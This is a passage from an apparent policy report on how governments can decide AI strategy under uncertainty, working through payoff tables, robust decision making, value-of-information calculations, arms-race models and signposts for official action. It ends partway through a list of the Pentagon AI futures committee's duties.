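The first table leaves out what a rival does, which matters most for military gains. Suppose $40 billion of the crash programme's $60 billion payoff comes from a military advantage over country B, which loses the same amount. If both countries run crash programmes, neither gets ahead. The next table shows the payoffs if AI proves transformative, with country A's listed first.

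| | B supports adoption | B runs a crash programme |
|---|---|---|
| **A supports adoption** | 20, 20 | −20, 60 |
| **A runs a crash programme** | 60, −20 | 20, 20 |

If AI proves gradual, each country still gains 10 by supporting adoption or loses 10 by running a crash programme, whatever the other does.

Leaving the hedge aside, suppose A and B both think transformation has a 50 per cent chance. If B supports adoption, A can expect 15 from doing the same or 25 from a crash programme. If B runs a crash programme, A can expect −5 from supporting adoption or 5 from running its own crash programme. A therefore does better with a crash programme whatever B does, and the same is true for B. Both run one and expect 5 each, although they could each expect 15 if both supported adoption.

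This is a *prisoner's dilemma*, a situation in which each side's best choice leaves both worse off. A government that calculates only its own expected value will miss this, because it will count $40 billion that disappears once the rival makes the same calculation and acts on it.

### Drexler's case against staking everything on winning

Eric Drexler, an engineer best known for early work on nanotechnology, argues in *Don’t Bet the Future on Winning an AI Arms Race* that no country can be confident of winning such a race. Experts disagree even about what current AI can do, and new methods keep upsetting predictions based on computing power. States also know little about what their rivals have learned. In 2023 investigators discovered that the Chinese hacking operation Volt Typhoon had been inside critical American infrastructure for years. Drexler expects this uncertainty to grow as AI automates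 more AI research.

Drexler's more surprising claim is that the danger could increase if the uncertainty went away, because a nuclear power that became sure it was losing might attack. For example, it could explode a nuclear weapon high above the leading country's coast, which would destroy the electronics in data centres hundreds of kilometres inland without directly killing anyone. The attacker's leaders might gamble that the victim would respond with a similar strike and not attack cities.

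A small increase in this danger is enough to change the decision in the payoff table. Suppose a crash programme in the transformative future raises the chance of a $500 billion war by three percentage points. That costs $15 billion in expected value and reduces the programme's payoff from 60 to 45, the same as the hedge's. Since the hedge also does better in the gradual future, it is the better choice unless the transformative future is certain. A war between nuclear powers would probably cost far more than $500 billion.

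Drexler proposes instead that rivals work towards arrangements that benefit all of them. They would develop ways to check each other's weapons without revealing sensitive details, and later use AI to produce defensive systems in large numbers. They could begin with joint work on verification and safety standards while continuing to compete. *Winning the AI Race is More Complicated Than You Think* similarly proposes that the United States and China start by sharing information about AI incidents.

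This argument is more convincing against betting everything on a race than against racing at all. In the example of A and B, neither country was confident of winning, but both ran crash programmes because each feared being the only one without one. Verification would help only if it could show that the other side was holding back, and software is much easier to hide than missiles. Drexler says the early steps have very little downside, which is true of exchanging accident reports but less obviously true of sharing safety methods that might help a rival build stronger systems.

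Writing for RAND, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) propose a strategy that relies less on the rival's goodwill. Under their "AGI Rideout", the United States would make its AI industry harder to disrupt and prepare ways to counter an opponent's new AI-enabled weapons. They say it is not a plan for winning the race. A country that could survive being second would have less reason to attack the leader or to run a crash programme out of fear.

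### Robust decision making

Drexler lists too many uncertainties for a table with two columns. *Robust decision making*, a method that RAND researchers developed, tests plans against hundreds or thousands of possible futures. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) contrasts it with the usual practice of predicting the future and then choosing the best plan for it. That practice works when the prediction is accurate and everyone accepts it. Otherwise, people either argue about the prediction and never get to the plan, or agree on a plan that fails when the future turns out differently.

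The method starts from a plan and looks for the futures in which it would fail.

1. The decision-makers set out their goals, their possible plans and what they are unsure about.
2. Analysts use a computer model to work out how each plan would perform under many combinations of assumptions.
3. They search the results for the conditions that best separate success from failure.
4. The decision-makers compare ways of fixing the weaknesses, including what each would cost, and then return to the first step with improved plans.

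A water agency in southern California used the method to check its long-term plan, which had ignored climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 cases. In 120 of them, the plan cost at least 20 per cent more than the agency's best estimate, counting the cost of shortages. The plan worked reasonably well unless three things happened together: rainfall dropped by at least 10 per cent, at least 3 per cent less of that rain soaked into the ground, and climate change affected imported water more than expected.

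The agency could then stop arguing about which climate forecast was right. Keeping the same plan but checking supply against demand every five years, and responding to any large gap, cut the number of expensive cases from 120 to about 30. The agency chose to combine these checks with expanded water recycling and more storage of water from wet years, which reduced the number to 25. Even customers who doubted climate change supported the result.

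The same steps can test the staged hedge. Its weak point is the $45 billion payoff, which depends on expanding in time. Suppose that each year the expansion takes after AI starts to take off costs $7.5 billion, and that the first table assumed two years. The government wants to keep its regret below $20 billion in every future. It could also spend $2 billion now on power connections and trained staff to finish the expansion a year sooner.

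| Years needed to expand | Regret if AI is transformative | Regret with $2 billion of preparation |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 7.5 | 2.0 |
| 2 | 15.0 | 9.5 |
| 3 | 22.5 | 17.0 |
| 4 | 30.0 | 24.5 |

The hedge fails only when AI is transformative and the expansion takes three years or more. The preparation fixes the three-year case and raises the regret only from 4 to 6 if AI proves gradual. It does not fix the four-year case, so a government that takes four years to connect a data centre to the grid doesn't really have a hedge.

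The method can also reveal an unnoticed assumption that determines the answer. After the attacks of 11 September 2001, the US government agreed to cover part of insurers' losses from very large terrorist attacks. In 2007 Congress debated whether renewing the scheme would cost taxpayers money. The Treasury and the Congressional Budget Office concluded that it would, but they had assumed that Congress would pay nothing to uninsured property owners after an attack. Lempert and colleagues report that RAND varied 17 uncertain factors and found that compensation for these owners was one of the two that mattered most. Under almost any other assumption about compensation, the scheme saved taxpayers money. Congress renewed it.

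Both examples come from the researchers who developed the method, and they show that it helped people agree, not that the plans later worked well. Also, 25 failures in 200 cases do not mean a 12.5 per cent chance of failure, because some cases may be much more likely than others.

A bigger difficulty for AI is that the method needs a model of how actions lead to outcomes. Engineers understand how rain reaches a reservoir much better than anyone understands how a better language model would affect a war. RAND has used the method in defence. *Defense Resource Planning Under Uncertainty* (Lempert, Warren and colleagues, 2016) tested different mixes of munitions and found one strategy that was robust across a wide range of futures. But planners can count bombs and targets, which makes that problem easier to model than the effects of AI. *Tactical and operational exploratory modeling for AI* proposes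 that researchers build shared software to generate thousands of scenarios for AI policy. Until someone does that well, a large set of simulations could give a false impression of precision.

A ministry without a model can run the test by writing a scenario. The AI Futures Project, the group behind *AI 2027*, recommends this in *Scenario Scrutiny for AI Policy*. Its staff try to write a plausible, detailed story in which a proposed policy makes the world better, and they think many proposals fail at that step. For the staged hedge, the writer would have to say who notices the signpost, who releases the money and how long the builders take.

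### Eight possible worlds

Sullivan and Feldman (2026), in *Geopolitics in the Age of Artificial Intelligence*, an article for Foreign Affairs, offer a simpler way to test plans against several futures. Jake Sullivan was US national security adviser from 2021 to 2025, and Tal Feldman built AI systems for the government. They ask three questions:

- Will AI progress lead to superintelligence, or will it be "bounded and jagged", meaning that it levels off for a long time and remains much better at some tasks than others?
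- Will breakthroughs be easy for rivals to copy, or hard?
- Is China racing to build the most advanced AI, or concentrating on using AI and copying American advances later?

Two answers to each question give eight worlds, and the best American policy differs between them.

| | China is racing | China is not racing |
|---|---|---|
| **Superintelligence, hard to copy** | World 1: consider a government-led crash programme, tighten export controls as far as possible and seek limits with China | World 2: protect the lead, slow down for safety and give allies secure access |
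| **Superintelligence, easy to copy** | World 3: strengthen defences, keep up at the frontier and work with China to keep AI from terrorists | World 4: use a brief lead to build defences, and invest in robotics |
| **Bounded AI, hard to copy** | World 5: fund research for the long term and get AI into wide use at home and abroad | World 6: concentrate on safety and on spreading the benefits |
| **Bounded AI, easy to copy** | World 7: spread American systems abroad quickly, perhaps by releasing open models | World 8: compete mainly on sales and wide use, as with 5G mobile networks |

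The value of export controls varies greatly between the worlds. They are most valuable in World 1. In World 7 they help less and in extreme cases could even hurt the United States, because China could copy American advances anyway while American firms would have more trouble selling abroad.

Sullivan and Feldman think a few priorities make sense in most of the worlds: computing power and the energy to run it, robotics and advanced manufacturing, basic research and skilled people, managing the risks of AI, getting other countries to use American systems, and working with allies. They advise the government to choose the world it thinks most likely as a base case and test each policy against it. It should then check which policies would also work in the other worlds, which it could reverse, and which would do damage if the base case were wrong. They also want the government to prepare a plan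 for each world and intelligence agencies to watch for signs that a different world is becoming more likely.

The framework helps identify what people disagree about. Two officials may disagree about export controls because one assumes World 1 and the other World 7. The framework also shows how many conditions a crash programme depends on. Suppose an official puts the chance of superintelligence at 40 per cent, the chance that it will be hard to copy at 50 per cent and the chance that China is racing at 70 per cent. If these are independent, the chance of World 1 is 0.4 × 0.5 × 0.7 = 14 per cent. If the crash programme in the payoff table has a payoff of 60 in World 1 and −10 in every other world, its expected value is slightly below zero, while supporting adoption has an expected value of 14.

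However, the answers are probably not independent. Sullivan and Feldman expect China to start racing "overnight" if the United States reached superintelligence. If superintelligence made a Chinese race certain, the chance of World 1 would rise to 20 per cent and the crash programme's expected value would rise to 4, which is still well behind.

The present evidence does not clearly match one world either. Rivals copy frontier models within months, but Huawei is about four years behind Nvidia in chips, so the second question has different answers for models and chips. The list of shared priorities is also long enough to include most of what a technology ministry already does. Officials can use it to decide what to keep in nearly every world, but not what to cut when money runs short. *Building a U.S. National Strategy for the Artificial Intelligence Era* (Mazarr and Agachi, 2025) takes a similar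 approach. It compares six broad strategies and looks for "no-regret" steps that could begin before the government settles on one. Strictly speaking, a no-regret step would have to be the best choice in every future, and very few steps that cost money meet that standard.

### Counting the cost of accidents

The payoffs so far leave out most of the harm that AI might do while in use. Jackson argues for subtracting this harm from AI's benefits, starting from the sociologist Charles Perrow's theory of *normal accidents*. Perrow held that accidents are inevitable in systems whose parts interact in unforeseen ways and that run too fast or are too closely connected for anyone to stop a failure from spreading. In 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed computers around the world and cost about $13 billion. AI agents that act on their own in connected systems could cause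 similar failures more often.

American debate usually treats AI as one race. Jackson builds on earlier work that counts five:

1. developing AGI;
2. adopting AI across the economy;
3. leading the global market for AI systems;
4. using AI for military and intelligence advantage;
5. avoiding a race to the bottom on safety that ends in a large disaster.

Countries that handle accidents well could benefit, according to Jackson, yet neither the American nor the Chinese AI strategy treats this ability as a source of national advantage. Jackson describes four futures, from large net benefits to large net costs, and compares the winner of the race to advanced AI with a runner-up that starts later but has 5 per cent lower costs from accidents and disruption. The runner-up ends up ahead in the two middle futures.

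The result depends heavily on how large the costs are. The table below uses invented figures for the four futures. Both countries gain 100 a year from AI before costs, and the winner starts three years earlier.

| Future | Winner's costs a year | Winner's net benefit | Runner-up's net benefit | Time for the runner-up to catch up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Large net benefit | 40 | 60 | 62 | 90 years |
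| Small net benefit | 90 | 10 | 14.5 | 7 years |
| Small net cost | 102 | −2 | 3.1 | Ahead from the start |
| Large net cost | 200 | −100 | −90 | Ahead from the start |

A 5 per cent advantage in costs therefore matters a great deal when AI does almost as much harm as good, and very little otherwise. Accidents so far have been relatively minor. The CrowdStrike failure cost American firms a little over $5 billion. If AI caused one failure of that size every month, the United States would lose about $60 billion a year, which is 2 to 8 per cent of the middle estimates of AI's economic benefit after ten years. Even if losses were 8 per cent of the benefit, the runner-up would need almost 700 years to catch up.

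But Jackson also counts crime, unrest among displaced workers and diseases designed with AI's help. One pandemic could cost trillions of dollars, so a country's costs might stay near 8 for years and then jump past 100.

Other assumptions also favour the runner-up. Jackson assumes that both countries get the same benefits, although in the second row the winner would stay ahead for good with only 5 per cent more. Jackson also holds each country's costs constant, although the winner could learn from its accidents or copy the runner-up's methods. If the winner matched those methods within five years, the runner-up would have made up only 22.5 of the 30 it was behind.

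Harm can spread across borders too. Suppose that, in the third row, the winner's accidents cost the runner-up 20 a year during the three years before it has its own advanced AI. The runner-up would then start 54 behind and take more than ten years to catch up. Jackson acknowledges such a deficit in a note, and sets aside the possibility that a rival would sabotage the winner. The argument also excludes the extreme futures, including one in which the first country to build advanced AI gains a lasting lead so large that later costs hardly matter. People who favour a crash programme usually have that future in mind, so they could accept all of Jackson's arithmetic without changing their view.

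The arithmetic leaves out what the winner spends on the race, and including it would help the runner-up. American investment in advanced AI already runs to hundreds of billions of dollars a year, and a country that adopts the technology later can avoid much of that spending.

Many resilience measures are cheap and useful in most futures, so the case for them doesn't depend on the second most likely future occurring. A company can limit how many orders an AI agent may place in an hour, so that a mistake produces ten unwanted deliveries instead of ten thousand. A power company can keep a way to run the grid without AI. Data centre operators can develop a way to shut down one customer's faulty system without cutting off everyone else.

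Accident costs can also change the choice between the original three plans. Suppose that if AI is transformative, a crash programme causes $20 billion in accident losses because agencies install new systems before testing them properly, while the hedge causes $5 billion. Both plans then pay $40 billion in that future, and the hedge still pays $16 billion more if AI is gradual, so the crash programme would no longer be the better choice at any probability. Its supporters would have to show that it could move fast without causing many more accidents, or that being first is worth much more than $60 billion.

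## Working out how much analysis is worth doing

A government deciding whether to support adoption, launch a crash programme or make a staged hedge can choose now or pay for a study first. The *value of information* is how much the study is expected to improve the outcome of the decision. If that value is less than the cost of the study, the government should decide without it.

### What perfect knowledge would be worth

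Canessa, Guillera-Arroita and colleagues (2015), in *When do we need more data?*, a guide for ecologists, start with a study that is never wrong:

Value of perfect information = expected payoff when choosing after learning the answer − expected payoff of the best choice now

Suppose the government thinks AI has a 20 per cent chance of proving transformative. With the payoffs given, the best choice now is the hedge, which has an expected payoff of 0.2 × 45 + 0.8 × 6 = $13.8 billion. If the government could learn which future was coming before it chose, it would run the crash programme in the transformative future, for a payoff of $60 billion, and support adoption in the gradual one, for a payoff of $10 billion. Its expected payoff would then be 0.2 × 60 + 0.8 × 10 = $20 billion. Perfect knowledge is therefore worth 20 − 13.8 = $6.2 billion, and no study of the question can be worth more.

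### What an imperfect study is worth

Now suppose a study would give the right answer 70 per cent of the time, whichever future is coming.

1. The study gives the answer "transformative" with a probability of 0.2 × 0.7 + 0.8 × 0.3 = 38 per cent. The chance of transformation then rises to 0.14 ÷ 0.38 = 37 per cent. The hedge is still the best plan, and is now worth $20.37 billion.
2. It gives the answer "gradual" the other 62 per cent of the time. The chance of transformation falls to 0.06 ÷ 0.62 = 10 per cent, and supporting adoption becomes the best plan, worth $10.97 billion.
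3. With the study, the government can expect 0.38 × 20.37 + 0.62 × 10.97 = $14.54 billion. The study is worth 14.54 − 13.8 = $0.74 billion.

A quicker check is to count only the cases where the study changes the choice, which are those where its answer is "gradual". That answer is right in 56 per cent of all cases, and switching from the hedge to adoption gains $4 billion. It is wrong in 6 per cent of all cases, and switching loses $25 billion. The expected gain from the study is therefore 0.56 × 4 − 0.06 × 25 = $0.74 billion.

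If the government starts from 30 per cent instead, the same study is worth nothing. A "transformative" result raises the chance to 50 per cent and a "gradual" one lowers it to about 16 per cent. The hedge is the best plan between 14 and 52 per cent, so the government would choose it whatever the study found.

| Chance that AI proves transformative | Best plan now | Value of perfect knowledge ($ billion) | Value of the 70% study ($ billion) |
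|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | Support adoption | 4.0 | 0.67 |
| 20% | Staged hedge | 6.2 | 0.74 |
| 30% | Staged hedge | 7.3 | 0 |
| 50% | Staged hedge | 9.5 | 2.85 |
| 70% | Crash programme | 6.0 | 0.21 |

Perfect knowledge is worth more when the chance is 30 per cent than when it is 20 per cent, but the real study is worth less. Advisers who disagree about AI may also find it easier to agree on a study than on a plan. An adviser who puts the chance at 14 per cent would value this study at about $1.4 billion, and one who puts it at 49 per cent would value it at $2.7 billion. However, one at 30 per cent would consider it a waste of money.

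### When a study is worth its cost

Analysis is worth more when the stakes are large, the choice is close, the study is informative and its result arrives before the government commits. Large stakes alone do not make a study worth doing. If every payoff in the example were a thousand times larger, the 70 per cent study would be worth $740 billion at a 20 per cent chance of transformation and still nothing at 30 per cent.

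Canessa and colleagues use an invented case about a rare frog to show that a test is worth most when the choice is close. Managers can leave 100 frogs where they are or move 50 of them to a new site. After ten years they can expect 135 frogs if the new site is free of a deadly fungus, 55 if the fungus is present, and 100 if they move none. With even odds of fungus, a single imperfect test is worth about 10 frogs. If the managers already put the chance of fungus below 6 per cent or above 74 per cent, the test is worth nothing, because no result would change their decision. Its value peaks at about 43 per cent, close to the point where moving the frogs and leaving them have the same expected result.

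People often overvalue studies that are only partly informative. Bickel (2008), in *The Relationship Between Perfect and Imperfect Information in a Two-Action Risk-Sensitive Problem*, describes an oil company that expects a well to earn $10 million, give or take $20 million. Perfect knowledge of the well's value would be worth almost $4 million. A seismic survey costs $2 million, and its results have a correlation of 0.5 with the true value. By Bickel's formula, the survey is worth about $0.8 million to a company that cares only about average profit, which is less than it costs. The company would be wrong to conclude that the survey is worth buying because it costs less than perfect knowledge is worth, or that it is worth $2 million because it is half as good as perfect knowledge.

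More accurate evidence can be worth much more than a similar amount of less accurate evidence. At a 30 per cent chance of transformation, improving the study's accuracy from 70 to 80 per cent raises its value from nothing to $2.1 billion.

Waiting for a study's result can cost nearly as much as the study is worth. Suppose AI has a 20 per cent chance of being transformative, and a year's wait would cut the hedge's payoff in that case from $45 billion to $40 billion. The government loses that $5 billion in the 14 per cent of cases where AI is transformative and the study correctly identifies it. The expected cost is $0.7 billion, which leaves the study worth only $0.04 billion. The government could avoid most of this cost by starting the hedge while the study runs, provided it can cancel the early work cheaply.

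An official rarely has figures this neat, but even a rough calculation can rule out a study that isn't worth doing. Rice (1974), in *The Economics of Decision Making*, treats the design of an analysis as a decision in its own right. Analysts begin with a simple model, use it to see which uncertainties affect the choice, and drop the rest. Rice finds that, for many problems, the value of gathering more data depends on how far the best estimate is likely to move. Before commissioning a report on AI, an official can therefore ask the analysts how far it might move the estimate, and ask the cabinet which plan it would choose at each end of that range. If the plan is the same at both ends, the report may still help explain the decision to voters but won't improve it.

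### The case for doing more analysis as the stakes grow

Analysis costs very little compared with the choices it informs. A study worth $0.74 billion would return almost 250 times the $3 million annual cost of the ten analysts in the earlier example. If the cabinet had only a 1 per cent chance of acting on the result, the study would still be worth $7.4 million.

Governments also cannot acquire expertise at short notice. In Wiblin (2026), *Toby Ord on where AGI timelines go wrong*, the Oxford philosopher Toby Ord gives an example from the Cold War. The United States and the Soviet Union wanted to reduce their fleets of nuclear bombers, but each needed proof that the other had done so. Someone eventually suggested sawing the bombers in half where the other side's spy planes could see them. Ord thinks people come up with such ideas only after working on a problem for a long time. A government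 that waits until a crisis to think about inspecting data centres may have only a few crude options.

Some people who oppose early regulation also want more study. Wallsten, Lam and Lovin (2025), in *Comments filed with the Office of Science and Technology Policy*, told the US government that there was very little evidence about whether or what to regulate. They called for systematically measuring AI's benefits and harms and carefully studying catastrophic risks, whose probability and cost nobody can estimate reliably. Studying first lets a government use good measurements to decide later whether to tighten its rules or leave them alone.

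Low cost and large stakes justify starting an analysis more clearly than expanding one. If a government already employs 200 analysts, the case for hiring another depends on how much that person would add.

### The case against

Each extra study usually adds less value than the one before, though the first few may not follow this pattern. At a 30 per cent chance of transformation, one study that is 70 per cent accurate is worth nothing. Two independent ones are together worth $1.9 billion, because two matching answers are enough to change the plan. A third adds only $0.1 billion and a fourth adds $1.2 billion. However many studies the government buys, their total value cannot exceed $7.3 billion. The total grows much more slowly if the studies share their data, as many economic estimates of AI's effects do, and a second study that repeats the first one's evidence adds nothing. *Why shouldn't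 I collect more data?* (Holden, Akinlotan and colleagues, 2024) reports that conservation researchers, who have used these methods for years, often find that more data would not substantially improve decisions.

Analysts and ministers who work on AI have less time for other dangers. A government should compare what one more analyst or hour of cabinet time would achieve on each danger, not how much damage each could do. The same applies to money for preventing disasters.

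*Delusions of Grand Strategy* (Edelstein and Krebs, 2015) raises a deeper objection, that strategic plans can depend on things a state doesn't know. Since 1986, US law has required the president to send Congress a national security strategy. Edelstein and Krebs argue that such planning assumes a state can compare the costs and benefits of its options and then carry out its choice, even though rivals deceive it and change their aims, and its own agencies fight each other. In 2010 an independent panel reviewed the Pentagon's main planning exercise and found that it had become a way to justify decisions already made.

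They also argue that planning leads officials to exaggerate threats. Officials who join a review seldom want to conclude that nothing needs to change, and a department that finds more dangers can ask for a larger budget. Missing a real threat also hurts an official more than warning of a false one. In 1994, after the Soviet Union had collapsed, President Clinton called the dangers facing the country "more diverse" in his first strategy. Published plans can also alarm rivals. The Obama administration described its "pivot" to Asia as compatible with better relations with China, but Beijing took it as the start of an attempt to contain China.

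Edelstein and Krebs recommend that governments deal with specific problems as they arise, listen to competing views, experiment on a small scale, and tolerate small failures. In reply, The National Interest's *Why Grand Strategy Still Matters in a World of Chaos* accepts that grand strategy is hard to get right but argues that having one is much better than having none. *Debra Decker's Letter to Foreign Affairs on National Security* points out that companies and state governments face similar uncertainty and still find planning valuable.

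The objection is much stronger against a public document about AI's place in national destiny than against a study of whether to buy a particular drone. A narrow study can recommend against buying, and the ministry can later check whether that was right. Reacting to problems as they arise also works badly when the response takes years to build, as with staff or power supplies.

The warning about exaggerated threats applies to narrow studies too, but leaders can partly correct for exaggeration. A team that always predicts transformation provides no information, but one that only leans that way can be very useful. Suppose a team recognises a transformative future 95 per cent of the time but a gradual one only 40 per cent of the time. At a 20 per cent chance of transformation, it would be right only about half the time, yet its work would be worth $1.03 billion, more than that of the evenly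 balanced team. When a team with this bias predicts gradual change, the government can safely drop the hedge. This works only if the government knows roughly how strong the bias is.

### How information can make a race more dangerous

A government acting alone can ignore an unhelpful study, so apart from the cost and delay, the study cannot leave it worse off on average. In a race, a study can leave a government worse off because each side reacts to what the other knows. *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) shows how, using a model of two states competing to build a powerful and dangerous technology.

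Each state starts with some level of capability and decides how much of it to devote to safety. Each unit it devotes to safety reduces its performance in the race by one unit. The winner uses the technology and, if it has neglected safety, may cause a disaster that harms both sides equally. States cut safety more when they are bitter rivals, because losing is then worse for them.

The results depend on *decisiveness*, which measures how much a small lead improves a state's chance of winning. If *m* is decisiveness, then

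Chance of winning = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−m × lead in performance))

A lead of 0.2 gives a 55 per cent chance of winning when decisiveness (*m*) is 1 and an 88 per cent chance when it is 10. Higher decisiveness generally makes the race more dangerous because a state gains more by cutting corners.

Emery-Xu and colleagues then vary what the states know. The race is at least as safe when neither state knows even its own capability as when each knows only its own, because a state that can't tell whether cutting corners would help is reluctant to do it. Telling both states each other's capability can make the race safer or more dangerous, depending on the gap between them. If the gap is large, the laggard is unlikely to catch up, so both states can be more careful. If they find that they are close, both cut safety to get ahead. In the most decisive version of the race between bitter rivals, a lead of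 0.45 in capability brings a 50 per cent chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.09 brings a 90 per cent chance.

Averaged over all possible gaps, public knowledge makes the race safer when decisiveness (*m*) is low and more dangerous when it is high. With strong rivalry, the effect reverses when *m* is about 6, where a lead of 0.2 gives a 77 per cent chance of winning.

Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the pattern with four historical cases:

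| | The laggard is close behind | The laggard is far behind |
|---|---|---|
| **Capabilities are secret** | Lower risk: South Africa built nuclear weapons without setting off a race | Higher risk: the United States rushed to build missiles |
| **Capabilities are public** | Higher risk: the space race after Sputnik | Lower risk: most states stay out of the nuclear race under the Non-Proliferation Treaty |

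In the missile case, the US Air Force thought the Soviet Union was far ahead, and the Soviet leader Nikita Khrushchev boasted that his factories were "turning out missiles like sausages". By 1961 the United States had 40 long-range missiles and had learned that the Soviet Union had 4. Better intelligence could have prevented some of the rush, but perhaps not all of it, since the United States built more than 1,000 missiles by 1965, most of them after it knew it was ahead.

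Learning more about the technology itself can also raise the danger. In 1939–40, estimates of the uranium needed for an atomic bomb ranged from one pound to 44 tons, and American, German and Soviet scientists were still publishing their results. By 1942 the estimates had narrowed enough for the United States to forecast when it could have a bomb. Secrecy and spending increased, and the race took priority over some safety concerns.

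The four cases were chosen to fit the model, so they only illustrate it. The model also treats what each side knows as fixed, while real governments boast, hide and spy. But it does give a reason for caution about studies that rank countries in AI. Rivals can test each other's published AI models and often match them within months, which puts AI nearest to the bottom left of the table, although companies also have unreleased models. Publishing accurate comparisons should calm the race if a small lead matters little, but could make it worse if a small lead could be decisive. Unfounded claims that AI is about to give someone a decisive lead are harmful in either case, because they make states act as if small leads were decisive. A government should therefore study how much a lead is worth before it publishes who has one, and it can keep some of its findings private.

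### Whether to study now or later

Early work can change more decisions than later work, but it has weaker evidence to draw on. In a 2014 essay, Ord called the difficulty of seeing distant problems *nearsightedness*. Someone who spends ten years on a specific danger may find that it was the wrong danger, or that others would have dealt with it anyway. Ord thought specific research done too early could be worth less than a tenth as much as the same research done later.

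Other kinds of work are worth more when done early, such as checking that an organisation is heading in the right direction, training people, and attracting others to the field. Research that has to proceed in stages also needs an early start, because adding staff at the end cannot make up for the missing years. A defence ministry could therefore train analysts and set up tests now, and leave a detailed study of a particular weapon until its design is clearer.

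When Ord wrote the essay, surveyed experts expected roughly human-level AI around 2040 or 2050, so there seemed to be decades in which to wait. The case for waiting is weaker now. In Forethought's *Broad Timelines* (2026), Ord gives about a 1 in 5 chance that AI will transform the world within five years, with a median date of 2038 and an 80 per cent range of 3 to 100 years. Ord argues that governments cannot wait for this uncertainty to clear, because it will probably last until the changes have begun. They should therefore prepare for early arrival somewhat more than its probability alone suggests, because they would be least ready for it. They should also keep some slow projects going, such as training doctoral students, that would be useful if AI takes longer.

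The value of information can help a government decide when to do a study. At a 20 per cent chance of transformation, a 70 per cent study now is worth $0.74 billion. Suppose that waiting two years would allow an 80 per cent study, worth $1.56 billion if it arrives in time. Waiting is better unless there is more than a 53 per cent chance that the government will have to commit itself before then. A ministry choosing a long-lived weapon next spring should do the study now, while one with no large decision due until 2029 can spend the time gathering data.

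### Sizing the effort from the stakes

Jones (2025), in *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?*, works in the other direction, from the size of a possible disaster to a budget. The question is how much to spend on reducing the risk that AI kills everyone, which is much broader than the cost of studying it. The main calculation assumes that:

- the risk is 1 per cent, and comes once, after ten years;
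- spending could remove at most half of it;
- spending an entire year's national income would remove half of that removable part;
- an American life is worth $10 million, the figure US agencies commonly use;
- the lives of future generations count for nothing.

After allowing for the ten years' wait, a life is worth about 120 years of average consumption. Removing half of a 1 per cent risk is then worth 120 × 0.01 × 0.5 = 0.6 of a year's income per person. A simple test shows whether any spending is worthwhile:

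Share removed by a year's income × years of spending × value of removing the risk > 1

Here the product is 0.5 × 10 × 0.6 = 3, so the first dollar spent yields about three dollars of benefit. Later dollars yield less, and the best budget is 15.8 per cent of national income a year for ten years.

Jones also ran 10 million simulations that varied the uncertain assumptions. The best budget averaged 8.1 per cent of income and was at least 1 per cent in about two-thirds of the runs. It was zero in 33.1 per cent of them, because the risk was very small or spending did too little to reduce it. If spending is only a fifth as effective as in the main calculation, the test result is 0.6 and the best budget is zero, even though the possible loss is just as large.

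In an article for Stanford's business school, Gilson (2026) reports Jones's conclusion that the United States should spend at least 1 per cent of its income, or more than $310 billion a year, on reducing AI risk. The weakest part of the estimate is its assumption about how effective the spending would be. Officials have long experience of valuing lives, but nobody has measured how much AI risk a billion dollars removes, and Jones assumes a wide range. The one-third of runs with no spending reflects the ranges Jones chose, so it isn't a measured probability that spending would fail.

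Jones's calculation still supports more analysis, even for someone who doubts the budget is justified. Suppose a government were about to spend $310 billion a year and thought there was a one-third chance that the money would do too little good to justify the cost. A perfect test of whether the spending works could then save it up to about $100 billion a year. A real test would be worth much less, but the government could start one for a tiny fraction of the full budget by funding a few safety projects with measurable results.

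## Assigning the work in government and checking that it is done

Even an excellent study of AI may change nothing if no minister has to respond to it. The German navy had working radar in 1939, but nobody had the job of connecting it to the air force's fighters. Once a government knows how much analysis it wants, it has to decide who will be responsible for the work, what information they can see and which plans they can change.

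### What a working arrangement needs

1. **A named owner.** One official answers for the work. If a committee owns it, each member can assume that someone else is dealing with it.
2. **Access to AI developers' information.** Companies have models they have not released, so officials who study only public products learn about new abilities late.
3. **Authority to change plans.** The owner can move money and staff, or can put a decision before the cabinet within a fixed time.
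4. **Signposts set in advance.** Each has a measurement, a threshold and an action.
5. **A date for review.** The arrangement ends on that date unless leaders renew it.

An arrangement can fail if it lacks any one of these. Suppose an official learns from a developer in March that a new model can break into hospital networks. If the hospitals' budget is fixed until January and the official cannot change it, the official can only write a letter expressing concern.

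### Three sample signposts

Sarma and colleagues suggested watching for AI that completes software projects lasting several weeks, or that automates most AI research. To use these ideas, a government has to set numerical thresholds and say what it will do when they are reached. The thresholds below are illustrative and assume the government has chosen the staged hedge.

| Signpost | Threshold | Action |
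|---|---|---|
| AI does AI research | In two monthly tests in a row, AI completes at least half of a set of month-long research projects without human help | Within 30 days, the cabinet decides whether to pay for the hedge's expansion |
| AI can attack military networks | An AI agent takes control of a copy of the air defence network in at least 3 of 10 attempts | Within 14 days, the air force cuts the links it can do without, starts repairs and rehearses fighting with the network down |
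| Firms adopt AI slowly | AI assists less than 8 per cent of working hours in both national surveys in 2030 | The finance ministry takes rapid growth out of its main budget forecast, and the cabinet reviews AI's economic effects yearly instead of monthly |

The first signpost requires two results in a row because a single test can be wrong. If each monthly test has an independent 5 per cent chance of a false alarm, the chance of at least one in a year is 1 − 0.95¹², or 46 per cent, while the chance of two in a row is under 3 per cent. Waiting for the second test delays the decision by a month, which would cost about $0.6 billion if AI was taking off, based on the earlier example's $7.5 billion a year. For the air defence network one bad result is enough, since the response is cheap and an enemy might not wait a month.

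The third signpost lets the government reduce its attention to AI. Without such a signpost, each surprise would add meetings and staff that nothing later removes. The 8 per cent threshold lies between the 5 per cent that the slow adoption path would reach by late 2030 and the 12 per cent that the fast path would reach. The signpost changes only economic planning, because slow adoption in offices is not evidence that networks are safe.

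The first signpost also shows why access to unreleased models matters. If officials can test only public models, and companies release their best models six months after building them, the signpost will be six months late. At $7.5 billion a year, that delay would cost almost $4 billion.

### The Pentagon's committee on future AI

In December 2025 the US Congress ordered the Department of Defense to set up an Artificial Intelligence Futures Steering Committee by 1 April 2026. The order is Section 1535 of the National Defense Authorization Act (NDAA), the law that sets defence policy each year. AGORA's *FY2026 NDAA, Section 1535* (2025), an entry in a database of AI laws, gives the text. The committee has six duties:

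- write a policy for evaluating, adopting and governing AI more advanced than any that exists, including AGI;
- analyse forecasts of how the technology will develop;
- assess what adversaries may do with AI, including whether they are pursuing AGI;
- study how advanced AI would affect military commanders;
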